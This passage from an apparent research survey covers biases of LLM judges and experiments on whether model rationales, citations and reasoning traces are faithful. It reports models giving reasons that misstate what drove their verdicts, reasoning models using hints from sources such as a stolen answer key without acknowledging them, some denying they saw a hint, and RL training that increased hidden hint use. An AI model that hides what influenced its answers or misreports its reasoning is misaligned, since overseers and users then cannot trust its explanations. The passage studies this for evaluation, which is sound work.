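Detailed answers had a higher win rate than concise ones, by 51 percentage points with human raters and 50 with GPT-4, so people here preferred longer answers about as much as the LLM judge did. When the opposing answers were of similar length, the difference fell to about 26 points for people and 27 for GPT-4, so roughly half of the original difference depended on the mismatch in length.

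Hu and colleagues conclude that length-controlled win rates are unreliable, because the regression gives concise answers a win rate of 35.2 per cent and human raters gave them 10.8. This seems too harsh, since the regression estimates how the votes would fall at equal length, and it is fairer to compare it with human votes on opponents of similar length. On that comparison, it is off by about 6 points for concise answers and 2 for detailed ones. It does worse on a third set of answers, for which the prompt asked for relevance and logic as well as detail, giving 49.4 per cent against the human raters' 58.9, so it is a rough substitute for matching the lengths.

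Even if people share the preference, it may not be justified, because human raters may also mistake thoroughness for quality. Their votes also affect how models write. Preference optimization, the training stage that Zhu and colleagues examined, tends to lengthen answers. The largest version of Tülu 2, an open model, wrote 184 words on average before this training and 267 after it, an increase of almost half. Its win rate rose by 8.3 points against ordinary opponents and by 7.0 against opponents whose answers were of similar length, so most of the gain remained.

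*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) puts the judge in a position closer to that of someone reading a rationale. Pairs of models argued for opposing answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read. Arguments of up to 300 words were more persuasive to GPT-4 Turbo than arguments of 100 words, and the LLM judges favoured longer arguments even when these were of lower quality.

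In a debate experiment by Khan and colleagues, debaters defended different answers to a question about a story, and GPT-4 Turbo judged between them. Software marked each quotation from the story as verified or unverified. GPT-4 Turbo picked the right answer most often when the debaters could only quote, less often when they could also argue in prose, and least often when they had prose alone. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the debater with the wrong answer, which can mislead more easily in free text. A longer rationale might therefore win a preference test and still leave its reader more likely to accept a wrong answer.

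### Length preference in later judges

The early results came from models that developers have since replaced. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, repeated the basic experiment with five judges between April and June 2025. For 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an answer of about 64 words and an expanded version of about 178 words that was meant to add no facts. Each judge's score was the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the judge always chose the longer answer. Soumik also made 25 pairs by cutting full answers to about 40 per cent of their length, so that the longer version was more complete.

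| Judge | Preference for padding, simple prompt | Reasoning before the verdict | Reasoning, rubric and order swap | Chose the complete answer, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

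With a simple prompt, three judges favoured padding, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter text. Claude's preference was a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could be chance. The preferences of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too large to be chance, though some of the expanded answers may have explained the same facts more clearly and deserved to win.

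Soumik takes the results on shortened answers as evidence that all five judges can recognise completeness. The evidence is convincing for GPT-4o and Claude, which chose the longer text when it was more complete but not when it was padded. It is weaker for the other three, since a judge that always chose the longer text would also score 100 per cent.

The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model. When Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, GPT-4o went from nearly neutral to clearly preferring padded answers, and Claude no longer leaned towards shorter ones. This may be because a longer answer gives a judge more to analyse. A researcher who tests a judge for length preference with one prompt cannot assume that the result holds for another.

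*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested more recent models for a related weakness. The judges scored answers to questions about images, first normally and then with both the question and the image blank. A sound judge should give almost the lowest score in the second case, because there is no longer anything for the answer to be right about. Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell by 99 per cent of the maximum possible amount, Claude Opus 4.5's (with reasoning mode on) by 92 per cent, and GPT-5.1's by only 20 per cent. A judge that gives a good score to an answer without a question must be relying largely on how the answer reads, which includes its length, although the experiment did not test length itself.

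### The order of the texts

Position bias is the effect of a text's place in the prompt on the judge's verdict. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues generated pairs of similar answers by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65.0 per cent of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2 per cent and Claude-v1 for 23.8 per cent. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first in 75 per cent of the pairs. This fell to 11.2 per cent when they changed the names of the assistants in the prompt, which means that much of the apparent effect of position was due to the label "Assistant A".

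Soumik's five judges showed almost no position bias on pairs of identical answers, with scores of 0.04 or less, but such pairs are easy to call a tie, and even judges from 2023 handled them correctly. He also had the judges compare 400 pairs of different answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human verdicts. When he counted every verdict that changed with the order as a tie, ties rose from 4 to 21 per cent of GPT-4o's verdicts and from 3 to 14 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These judges may not favour the first or the second answer on average, but the order still decides the outcome for a fair number of close pairs.

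Verdicts depend more on order when a judge compares more texts. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), most of the six judges kept the same verdict less than half the time when three or four answers were reordered. A judge's confidence does not reliably indicate whether its verdict will change with the order. In Khan and colleagues' debates, GPT-4 Turbo was on average less confident about verdicts that changed, but it was sometimes more than 98 per cent confident in a verdict that it then reversed.

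### Judging one's own work

Researchers often use the same few models to write rationales and to judge them, and a judge might favour its own writing, a bias called self-preference. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 per cent higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25 per cent higher. They considered the evidence of self-preference inconclusive, because these judges also favoured some other models and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

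Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured it with votes from Chatbot Arena. They took pairs in which one answer was the judge's own and compared two rates of agreement with the human voter:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | voter picked it) − P(judge picks the other answer | voter picked that one)

GPT-4 agreed with 1,852 of the 1,960 voters who had preferred its answer (94.5 per cent), but with only 118 of the 278 who had preferred the other model's answer (42.5 per cent). This difference of 52.0 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges. Some of the weaker models undervalued their own answers.

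This figure probably overstates GPT-4's partiality. Its answers won 88 per cent of these votes, mostly because it was the better model. When a voter chose the weaker model's answer, the vote may have reflected personal taste or a careless click, and an impartial judge might also have preferred GPT-4's answer. Separating self-preference from good judgment would require comparing GPT-4's ratings with those an equally capable judge, unconnected to either model, gave the same answers.

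Ye and colleagues made a similar comparison, but had models score single answers instead of choosing between two. Qwen2 gave its own answers an average of 7.64 points, while other models gave them 6.58. Claude 3.5 gave its own 7.04, while others gave them 6.55. GPT-4o scored its own answers only about a tenth of a point higher than the others did, and ChatGPT scored its own lower. Some models therefore seem to favor their own answers, but the effect is often small.

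Wataoka and colleagues propose that judges favour their own text because it is familiar to them. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text. Most of the open models they examined favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, whether or not the models had written them. They could not obtain GPT-4's perplexities, so the explanation is untested for the model with the strongest self-preference. If it is right, hiding the author's name will not help, because the judge responds to the style of the text. A judge from another company might not help much either if training on similar data has made the same phrasing familiar to it.

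### Citations, formatting and tone

A fake citation can sway an LLM judge that cannot check it. Ye and colleagues had an LLM invent a plausible source, such as a book with an author and a page number, and added it to one of two answers. GPT-4o kept its earlier verdict in 78.7 per cent of cases after the fake source was added, compared with 92.5 per cent when it judged unchanged pairs a second time, so the citation seems to have changed about one verdict in seven. ChatGPT was more susceptible (66.2 against 90.6 per cent), while GPT-4 Turbo was barely affected (84.6 against 85.6). These differences are approximate because the researchers used 150 pairs for the fake citations and apparently a larger set for the repeats. Invented books and quotations influenced the judges more than invented web addresses did.

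Khan and colleagues saw something similar with quotations from the story. They told the judges to trust only quotations that the software had marked as verified, but the judges sometimes believed unverified ones anyway. This weakness matters for rationales because fabricated quotations are among the errors a judge most needs to catch. Citations can also sway human readers.

Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's study. He gave the judges two versions of the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, bullet points and bold type, in both orders. On the scale from −1 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for the formatted version was +0.76, Claude Sonnet 4's +0.68, Llama's +0.40 and GPT-4o's +0.10. The preference was especially strong on factual questions, where Claude chose the formatted version every time, and weak or absent in creative writing.

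Formatting can make a text easier to read, so some preference for it may be reasonable. Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the same pairs and chose the formatted version 57 per cent of the time, while four of the five LLM judges chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. But the two people agreed with each other on only 53 per cent of the pairs, little better than chance, so it would take a larger group of readers to establish how much of the LLMs' preference is excessive. LLM judges comparing a bulleted rationale with a plain one could easily favour the bulleted one for its formatting.

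A confident tone can also sway a judge. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, rewrote one of two equivalent summaries in a more assertive tone without changing the facts. This shifted 4 to 11 per cent of verdicts towards the assertive summary in the five small open models they used as judges. Adding redundant text had an effect of the same size.

### Whether a judge's reasons explain its verdict

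LLM judges usually give a reason with their verdict, and researchers sometimes read these reasons to check that a judge is sound. But the reasons are self-explanations, and may not reflect what produced the verdict. Ye and colleagues found both cases. Some judges praised an answer for citations that were fake, so anyone who read the reason could see the mistake. When judges knew that an answer was a refined version of an earlier one, they tended to score it higher, but they never mentioned the refinement and their justifications changed little.

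Tapwal and colleagues studied this more systematically, reasoning that if two summaries stay the same, a misleading cue should not change the verdict or the explanation. They tried three kinds of cue: labels attributing one summary to an LLM and the other to older software, redundant text, and an assertive tone. With redundant text, 30 to 55 per cent of the explanations used wording that fitted the cue, such as praise for the padded summary's detail. With an assertive tone, 48 to 67 per cent did. Some explanations also changed when the verdict did not.

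A verdict can rest on several grounds, so a changed explanation does not prove that the judge misreported its reasons. But when a judge's explanation describes as "detail" a passage that only repeats earlier content in the summary, that reason is false, whether or not it affected the verdict. A reader who did not compare the summaries would probably accept it.

The results with labels are harder to interpret. All the movement in the judges' verdicts went in the direction the labels favoured when the labels were correct, but almost none did when they were swapped. The same pattern would appear if labels of any kind moved the judges towards the same summary. Tapwal and colleagues report that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 already stands for unrelated texts, which is implausibly large for two explanations of the same comparison. The changes of 0.14 to 0.18 with redundant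 text are more plausible. Tapwal and colleagues give no margins of error, and models of this size are much weaker than the judges most researchers use.

### Which remedies work

The most common remedy is to show each pair in both orders, as SuRe does in its ranking step. Soumik found that this could lower a judge's accuracy. On 200 pairs from LLMBar, a test that pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially appealing one, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4 to 62.3 per cent when conflicting verdicts counted as ties. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 83.5 to 76.0 per cent and Llama's from 66.5 to 60.0 per cent. But on MT-Bench, the same procedure slightly raised every judge's agreement with people.

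The scoring explains most of this difference. Human judges had called a tie on 24 per cent of the MT-Bench pairs, so a tie was often the correct verdict there, but on LLMBar it was always wrong. Suppose a judge picks the better of two texts in both orders for 60 pairs out of 100, picks the worse one in both orders for 15, and gives a verdict that depends on the order for the remaining 25. If each pair is shown once, in random order, the judge will be right on about half of those 25 and score about 72.5 per cent. If conflicting verdicts become ties and ties count as errors, the same judge scores 60 per cent, and on the 75 pairs with consistent verdicts it scores 80 per cent. Swapping the order is still worth doing because it identifies the pairs on which the judge is unreliable, but researchers should report those pairs separately and not count them as errors or ties.

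Length can be controlled more cleanly before judging than after it. Khan and colleagues asked their debaters for 100 words and rejected any argument shorter than 70 or longer than 150. Hu and colleagues chose opponents from the same 200-word range, and GPT-4's win rates then came within about a percentage point of those of human raters. But matching lengths has drawbacks. A writer may have to cut evidence or add filler to reach the target, and a system that can make its case in one sentence gets no credit for doing so. These drawbacks don't arise when lengths are already close, as they were for Kim and colleagues' summaries.

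Rubrics, which list the criteria a judge should apply, have a mixed record. Soumik's rubric had judges score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. On its own, it changed agreement with people on MT-Bench by only one or two points, and on LLMBar it lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5 to 58.5 per cent. Combining the rubric with step-by-step reasoning and order swapping raised agreement on MT-Bench much more, from 58.0 to 69.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5 to 71.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the same combination made four of the five judges more favourable to padding, so a method that improves agreement with people can also worsen length preference.

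Tapwal and colleagues similarly found that asking their judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made them more susceptible to redundant text, and the share of explanations that fitted the cue rose to between 48 and 70 per cent. In a stricter procedure, the judge first wrote notes on each summary with supporting quotations, could not change the notes afterwards, and based its scores and verdict on them alone. The share of explanations that fitted the cue then fell to between 15 and 26 per cent, and redundant text shifted at most 2 per cent of verdicts.

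Part of this improvement came from judges correctly declaring ties. When they saw equivalent summaries without labels, they did so 82 to 94 per cent of the time under the stricter procedure, but almost never with a simple prompt. It is less clear whether judges using the stricter procedure would also detect a small but real difference between two rationales.

Using a judge from a different model family than the writer is a sensible precaution against self-preference, although the two models may still share a preference for familiar text. Wataoka and colleagues suggest combining several judges and giving less weight to any judge for which a particular text is unusually predictable. However, a panel does little to correct a bias that its members share, and most of Soumik's judges favored formatted text.

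Finally, a judge needs some safeguard against being misled by the text it is judging. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 wrong answers to simple mathematics problems, including some problems it could solve on its own, and it accepted 14 of 20. It accepted six when it had to reason step by step first, and three when it had a reference solution. A persuasive but wrong rationale could mislead a judge in the same way.

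### A protocol for comparing two rationales

These experiments suggest a way to test whether judges prefer one kind of rationale to another while minimizing the influence of length, order and style.

1. Select questions that the system answered wrongly as well as ones it answered correctly, and give the judge the source passages.
2. Remove the names of the authors, convert both rationales to plain prose, and put citations in the same format. Check by software that every quotation appears in its source.
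3. Set the same word range for both kinds of rationale and discard any text outside it. Then repeat the comparison at the lengths the systems would normally produce, and report the two results side by side.
4. Have the judge write notes with quotations on each rationale before it states a preference, and allow it to declare a tie.
5. Run every pair in both orders. Report wins, losses, declared ties and reversed verdicts as four separate numbers.
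6. Use judges from at least two model families, neither of which wrote the rationales. Test each judge beforehand, with the exact prompt of the study, on pairs in which one text is a padded copy of the other.
7. Ask several people to judge a sample of the same pairs, and report how often they agree with the LLM judges and with each other on individual pairs.

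## Intervention experiments: whether the answer depends on the stated evidence

Researchers test what an answer depended on by changing something in the model's input, running the model again and comparing the two results. A rationale can be tested this way because it implies what the result should be. If the answer about honey really depends on the health service's page, then changing the age limit on that page should change both the answer and any explanation given for it.

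If editing the page changes the answer, that is good evidence that the model used the page. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may not have used the page, or it may have used the original version and then relied on another passage, or on its training, once the edited page conflicted with them. Researchers also need to compare the result with a rerun on the unedited page, because a model's answer can vary between runs even when nothing has changed.

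### Removing the evidence sentence

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defined two removal tests for rationales made up of text from the input. Let x be the whole input, r the rationale, and m the probability that the model assigns to its original answer.

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score means that removing the rationale made the model less confident in its answer. A negative score means that the model became more confident, which would be odd if the rationale were the reason for the answer. For sufficiency, by contrast, a score near zero is good, because the rationale alone was enough to produce the answer. The following probabilities are invented. In each row, a system answers "No" to the honey question and displays the health service's sentence about 12 months.

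| What the answer depends on | All passages | Sentence removed | Sentence alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The displayed sentence | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| That sentence or the one about botulism, whichever is present | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| What the model learned in training | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Only the sentence about botulism | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.52 |

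Sufficiency alone would give the best score to the model that ignores the passages. Comprehensiveness would give similar scores to a model with two good sources and one that used neither, and adding sufficiency would barely help distinguish them (second and third rows). Running the models without any passages would distinguish them, because only the model that relied on its training would still be confident.

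A rationale can match human judgment more closely than another and still be less faithful by these tests. DeYoung and colleagues had a model classify film reviews as positive or negative, then ranked the words by importance using several methods. One method used the model's attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to an internal summary of the text. Another, LIME, estimates importance from the model's responses to many altered copies of the text. The attention ranking agreed more closely with the words human annotators had marked (0.417 on a scale up to 1, against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for a random ranking). But removing LIME's words lowered the model's confidence more, by 0.187 on average, against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random words.

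Researchers still use both tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) records only whether the prediction changes after the removal, which also works for commercial models whose probabilities outsiders cannot see. It removes the same number of words for every type of explanation, since a type that selects more text would otherwise change more predictions and look more faithful.

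The usual objection to deletion is that it produces unnatural text. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) points out that a sentence with words removed may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the output may change because the input is strange and not because evidence is missing. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes "soft" versions of both tests, which keep each word in place but blank out part of its numerical representation, in proportion to the word's importance. These versions require access to the model's internals.

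The objection is weaker for evidence sentences, because a passage usually still reads normally with one whole sentence missing. Editing a fact keeps the text even more natural. But a model that has learned the twelve-month limit from many sources may keep its answer when the limit on the page is changed to eighteen months, because the edited page contradicts what it learned. The model could still have relied on the original page for its first answer.

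One could avoid the tests by building a system in which one component selects the evidence and another receives only that evidence and answers the question. DeYoung and colleagues regard rationales from such systems as faithful by construction. This does not quite hold when the second component is an LLM, because the model could read the selected evidence and still answer from what it learned in training.

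### The planting probe

Wallat and colleagues apply the same reasoning to citations. They call a citation faithful if the retrieved document it points to supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. Nobody can observe that effect directly, so they derive consequences that an experiment can check. Changing the relevant information in the cited document should change the statement or how the model arrives at it. Adding irrelevant material elsewhere should leave the citation unchanged, provided the answer stays the same.

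Wallat and colleagues tested the second consequence with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained specifically to answer from documents with citations. The model lists the documents it will cite, writes an answer without citations and then rewrites it with them. They gave it questions from Natural Questions with five passages each. From each answer they took a short cited statement, typically two to four tokens (words or pieces of words) such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a document that the model had not cited for it. Then they ran the model again. A bare phrase at the end of an unrelated text is not evidence, so they took a citation of the altered document as a sign of post-rationalization.

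| Where they planted the statement | Share of reruns that cited the altered document |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but never cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues calculated these percentages using only the reruns in which the original statement reappeared, which were 63 to 70 per cent of the total. The 12 per cent, for instance, is 116 of 936 such answers, from 1,344 attempts. Because the test assumes that the extra text does not change how the model produces its answer, the researchers describe it as preliminary and call for control settings that would support firmer conclusions.

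### A reproduction with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the probe in September 2026 and added such a control. Their base model, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, received five passages per question and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They took the four consecutive words with the most letters from each cited sentence and appended them to a passage the model had not cited for that sentence. They then found the sentence in the new answer that was most similar to the old one and checked whether it now cited the altered passage.

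In one case the question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited a passage from the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

A raw count of such cases does not show how many of them the planted words caused. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compare each planted run with a run on the same passages without the added words:

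attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

For retrieved passages that the model had not cited, the second term is zero almost by definition. Removing the four words restores the original input, and because the model always generated its most probable next word, it reproduces the original answer. The sample included only passages that the original answer did not cite for this sentence.

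| Question set | Cited after planting | Cited without planting | Attributable rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 14.0% (10.4 to 17.8) |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 0 of 319 | 9.1% (6.2 to 12.0) |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 0 of 433 | 14.8% (11.8 to 18.2) |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 0 of 864 | 2.9% (1.8 to 3.9) |

The first three sets use passages from Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan cannot tell which of these differences explains RAGTruth's low rate, and they advise against quoting a figure from one set of questions as a property of the model.

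The control made a large difference when Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. They had selected these passages for being cited, so on a loose count, which accepts a citation anywhere in the new answer, 100 per cent of the answers on all four sets cited the passage without any planted words. With planted words, 79 to 90 per cent did. The high raw rate therefore reflected the sampling rule rather than frequent post-rationalization, and the attributable rate, which subtracts the control, was between −10 and −21 percentage points. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, planting raised the rate by 10.6 to 19.7 points, but only RAGTruth had enough questions to make that estimate reliable.

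The zeros in the control column follow from the design, because the sample contains only passages that the model had left uncited. They don't show what an arbitrary small edit would do, and anything that reshuffles the model's citations can only raise the rate at which these passages are cited. Khan and Bhuyan could have measured this effect by appending four unrelated words, but they did not include such a run.

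In another test, they replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question, with and without planted words. Without the planted words, the four models in the study cited the substituted passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases, which is reassuring. With the planted words, the base model's attributable rate was 10.8 per cent on Natural Questions and between 2.1 and 7.6 per cent on the other sets. A general reshuffling of citations would be unlikely to favour a passage about something else, so the planted words must have caused most of these citations.

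This does not overturn the 57 per cent for Command R+, because Wallat and colleagues obtained it with documents that the model had never cited in the first answer, so the sampling problem that produced 79 to 90 per cent does not arise. That problem is more likely to affect their 55 per cent, which is for documents the model had cited for something else. They describe counting only citations for the planted statement, which should remove most of the problem, but they had no control to confirm it.

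The two studies are also hard to compare. If 57 per cent applies only to the reruns in which the old statement reappeared, it corresponds to roughly 36 to 40 per cent of all reruns. Khan and Bhuyan did not filter their results this way, so the filter would explain part of the gap between 57 per cent and their 14.0 per cent on Natural Questions. The rest could come from differences in the models or in the planted text. Wallat and colleagues planted a complete statement that Command R+ had already given a citation, while Khan and Bhuyan's letter-counting rule can cut a sentence off before its point, as in "Heath Ledger plays the". Separating these explanations would require running both versions of the probe on a single model. The 57 per cent figure comes from one 2024 model under one procedure, and neither study estimates how often the citations in public products lack support.

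### Whether a moved citation proves the first one unused

Suppose someone appends "wait until the first birthday" to the beekeeper's page, and the system gives the same answer but now cites that page instead of the health service's page. This doesn't show whether the answer depended on the health service's page, because the experiment left that page in place. The model could have taken the twelve-month limit from the health service's page both times and then chosen a citation by matching words.

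Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model might instead have been clumsily following its instructions when it cited the altered passage. Their prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and after planting, the altered passage does contain the words of the claim. The limit of one citation per sentence makes the results harder to interpret, because a model that found the claim in two places had to drop one. Khan and Bhuyan have not checked by hand how many cases fit this explanation.

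A citation that moves to a passage with planted words shows that wording can determine which source the model names, even when a better source is available. The original citation therefore shouldn't be treated as a record of where the answer came from. A citation that doesn't move isn't reliable evidence either, because the model may have matched that page by its wording too. To learn whether the answer depended on the health service's page, a researcher has to change that page. A study that both edited the cited passage and planted words in another would show how often the citation follows wording and the answer also doesn't depend on the cited passage.

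### Hints that models do not mention

Self-explanations and reasoning traces may contain no citations, so researchers cannot always test whether a citation moves. Instead, they add something to the prompt to influence the answer, so that they know one cause in advance, and check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added features to prompts to suggest a particular answer, such as an opinion attributed to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their step-by-step explanations did not mention these features.

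Later studies applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write a long trace before answering. Anthropic reported in April 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint that had influenced its answer 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. When the prompt presented the answer as obtained through unauthorized access or similarly questionable means, the rates were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which a reasoning model used a hint but denied seeing one.

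In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that reasoning models described the influence of a cue much more often than other models did. R1 did so 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

Young ran the largest of these tests, with 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then again with hints that pointed to a wrong option. In one hint, a Stanford professor favoured that option; in another, the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation; in another, it came from a stolen answer key. When a model switched to the hinted option, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace acknowledged relying on the hint. The traces did so in 69.7 per cent of 10,276 cases. The rate was lowest for the supposed earlier answer (35.5 per cent) and the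 professor (53.9), and highest for the stolen key (79.4). Larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hints more often than smaller ones.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | Other models in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 39% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 25% |
| Chua and Evans | 59% | DeepSeek model without reasoning training, 7% |
| Young | 74.8% | From 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) |

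The three figures for R1 show how much the result depends on the set-up. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, so they were easier to mention. His judge also used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model in the meantime.

Even within Young's study, the measured rate of acknowledgement depends on the judge. A second method, which accepted certain phrases as acknowledgement and sent only unclear cases to a panel of LLMs, raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent. The professor figure most likely rose so much because the traces nearly always mentioned the professor but often did not present the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer. Young also assumed that the hint caused every switch to the hinted option, so some of the "unmentioned" hints may have had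 no effect. Rerunning the test with an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint would help show how often answers switch anyway, as it would in the planting probe.

The gap between the trace and the final answer may matter more to people who use these systems. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of traces referred to the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0 per cent and zero. Young takes this to mean that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of what is in the trace. Under either explanation, someone who reads only the final answer usually doesn't learn about the hint.

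Training that rewards short traces could make models omit the cue more often. Chua and Evans compared traces from the same reasoning model that mentioned the cue with traces that left it out, and found that the trace without the cue was shorter in 69 to 82 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. This may not hold everywhere. An earlier experiment that Young describes found that unfaithful traces were longer, and Young found no consistent relation between length and acknowledgement of the cue across the 12 models he tested.

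### Unfaithful or only incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over a vast number of operations, so any readable account of it must leave some out. A trace can omit the professor and still contain steps that led to the answer. It can also help an observer predict the model's other answers, and normalized simulatability gain measures this help.

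Zaman and Srivastava support this with several experiments, mostly on small open models. At least 80 per cent of the traces were unfaithful by the usual standard. They then replaced these traces with three dots, and in many settings the answer changed in more than a fifth of cases, so the model had been using the text. They also sampled repeatedly for each question. The chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the professor hint came close to 90 per cent for one model but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two. More samples made little difference when the hint was hidden in formatting or data tags.

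Their most direct evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c the trace written without the hint, c_h the trace written with it, and p the probability of the hinted answer.

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The first formula adds the hint but keeps the old trace, which the model wrote without the hint. The second leaves out the hint but uses the new trace, which the model wrote with it. Suppose p is 0.10 with the old trace and no hint, 0.35 with the old trace and the hint, and 0.40 with the new trace and no hint. The direct effect is then 0.25 and the indirect effect 0.30, so a good deal of the hint's influence passes through the trace, even though the trace doesn't mention the hint. In the main experiments with the professor hint, the indirect effect was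 reliably above zero for all three models on all three question sets.

This rules out the view that such traces are merely added to an answer that was already fixed. It is weaker evidence that readers can rely on them. A hint may lead a model to write a one-sided argument, which may then produce the answer. A reader would learn part of how the model reached its answer, but not why the argument was one-sided. Users also see only one trace, not whichever of 16 discloses the most. Whether omitting the hint makes the trace unfaithful or incomplete depends partly on definitions, but an auditor looking for improper influences would miss the hint either way.

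### Training on correct answers alone

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards to train models to search, read and answer. A program compares the model's final answer with a reference and rewards a match. This training might also teach a model to rely on its sources and cite them accurately. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents trained this way, all based on the Qwen model in their main experiment. The figures are attributable rates for planted words in uncited passages, so lower is better.

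| Model | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.0% | 9.1% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| Search-R1 | 12.8% | 13.4% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| ReSearch | 14.1% | 7.5% | 13.6% | 3.6% |
| R-Search | 14.7% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was reliably better at citing than the base model. R-Search did worse than the base model on all four datasets, though only the 3.0-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. Khan and Bhuyan estimate that they would probably have detected a change of about seven points, so they could have missed a small improvement.

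The result makes sense because the reward is the same whether the model cites the right passage or the wrong one. But the agents had learned to run their own searches over several turns, and this test made them answer in an unfamiliar format from five preselected passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 42 per cent of the Natural Questions items, against 30 per cent for the base model. The agents might cite differently when they run their own searches.

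*Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined the reasoning, rather than the citations, of agents that ran their own searches. An LLM judge decided whether the agent's reasoning after each search made proper use of the retrieved text. On Natural Questions, the reasoning of one version of Search-R1 passed 68.5 per cent of the time. Another version, which was also rewarded for correct formatting, answered slightly more questions correctly (48.8 against 48.0 per cent), but its reasoning passed only 24.1 per cent of the time. It often started the next search without discussing what it had found.

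Rewarding outcomes can also teach a model to exploit a hint without mentioning it. In a 2025 experiment that Young describes, reinforcement learning increased a model's use of hints that led to a reward, but the model acknowledged them in its traces less than 2 per cent of the time.

### Training on a judge's view of the reasoning

If answer rewards do not produce faithful rationales, an obvious alternative is to reward faithfulness as well. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, do this with a method named CRAFT. The model has to write a plan, a list of the documents it will use, its reasoning and its answer, in that order. An LLM judge then answers four yes-or-no questions:

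- Does the reasoning follow the plan?
- Does it cite only documents from the list?
- Does the answer follow from the reasoning?
- Do the cited documents support the claims in the reasoning?

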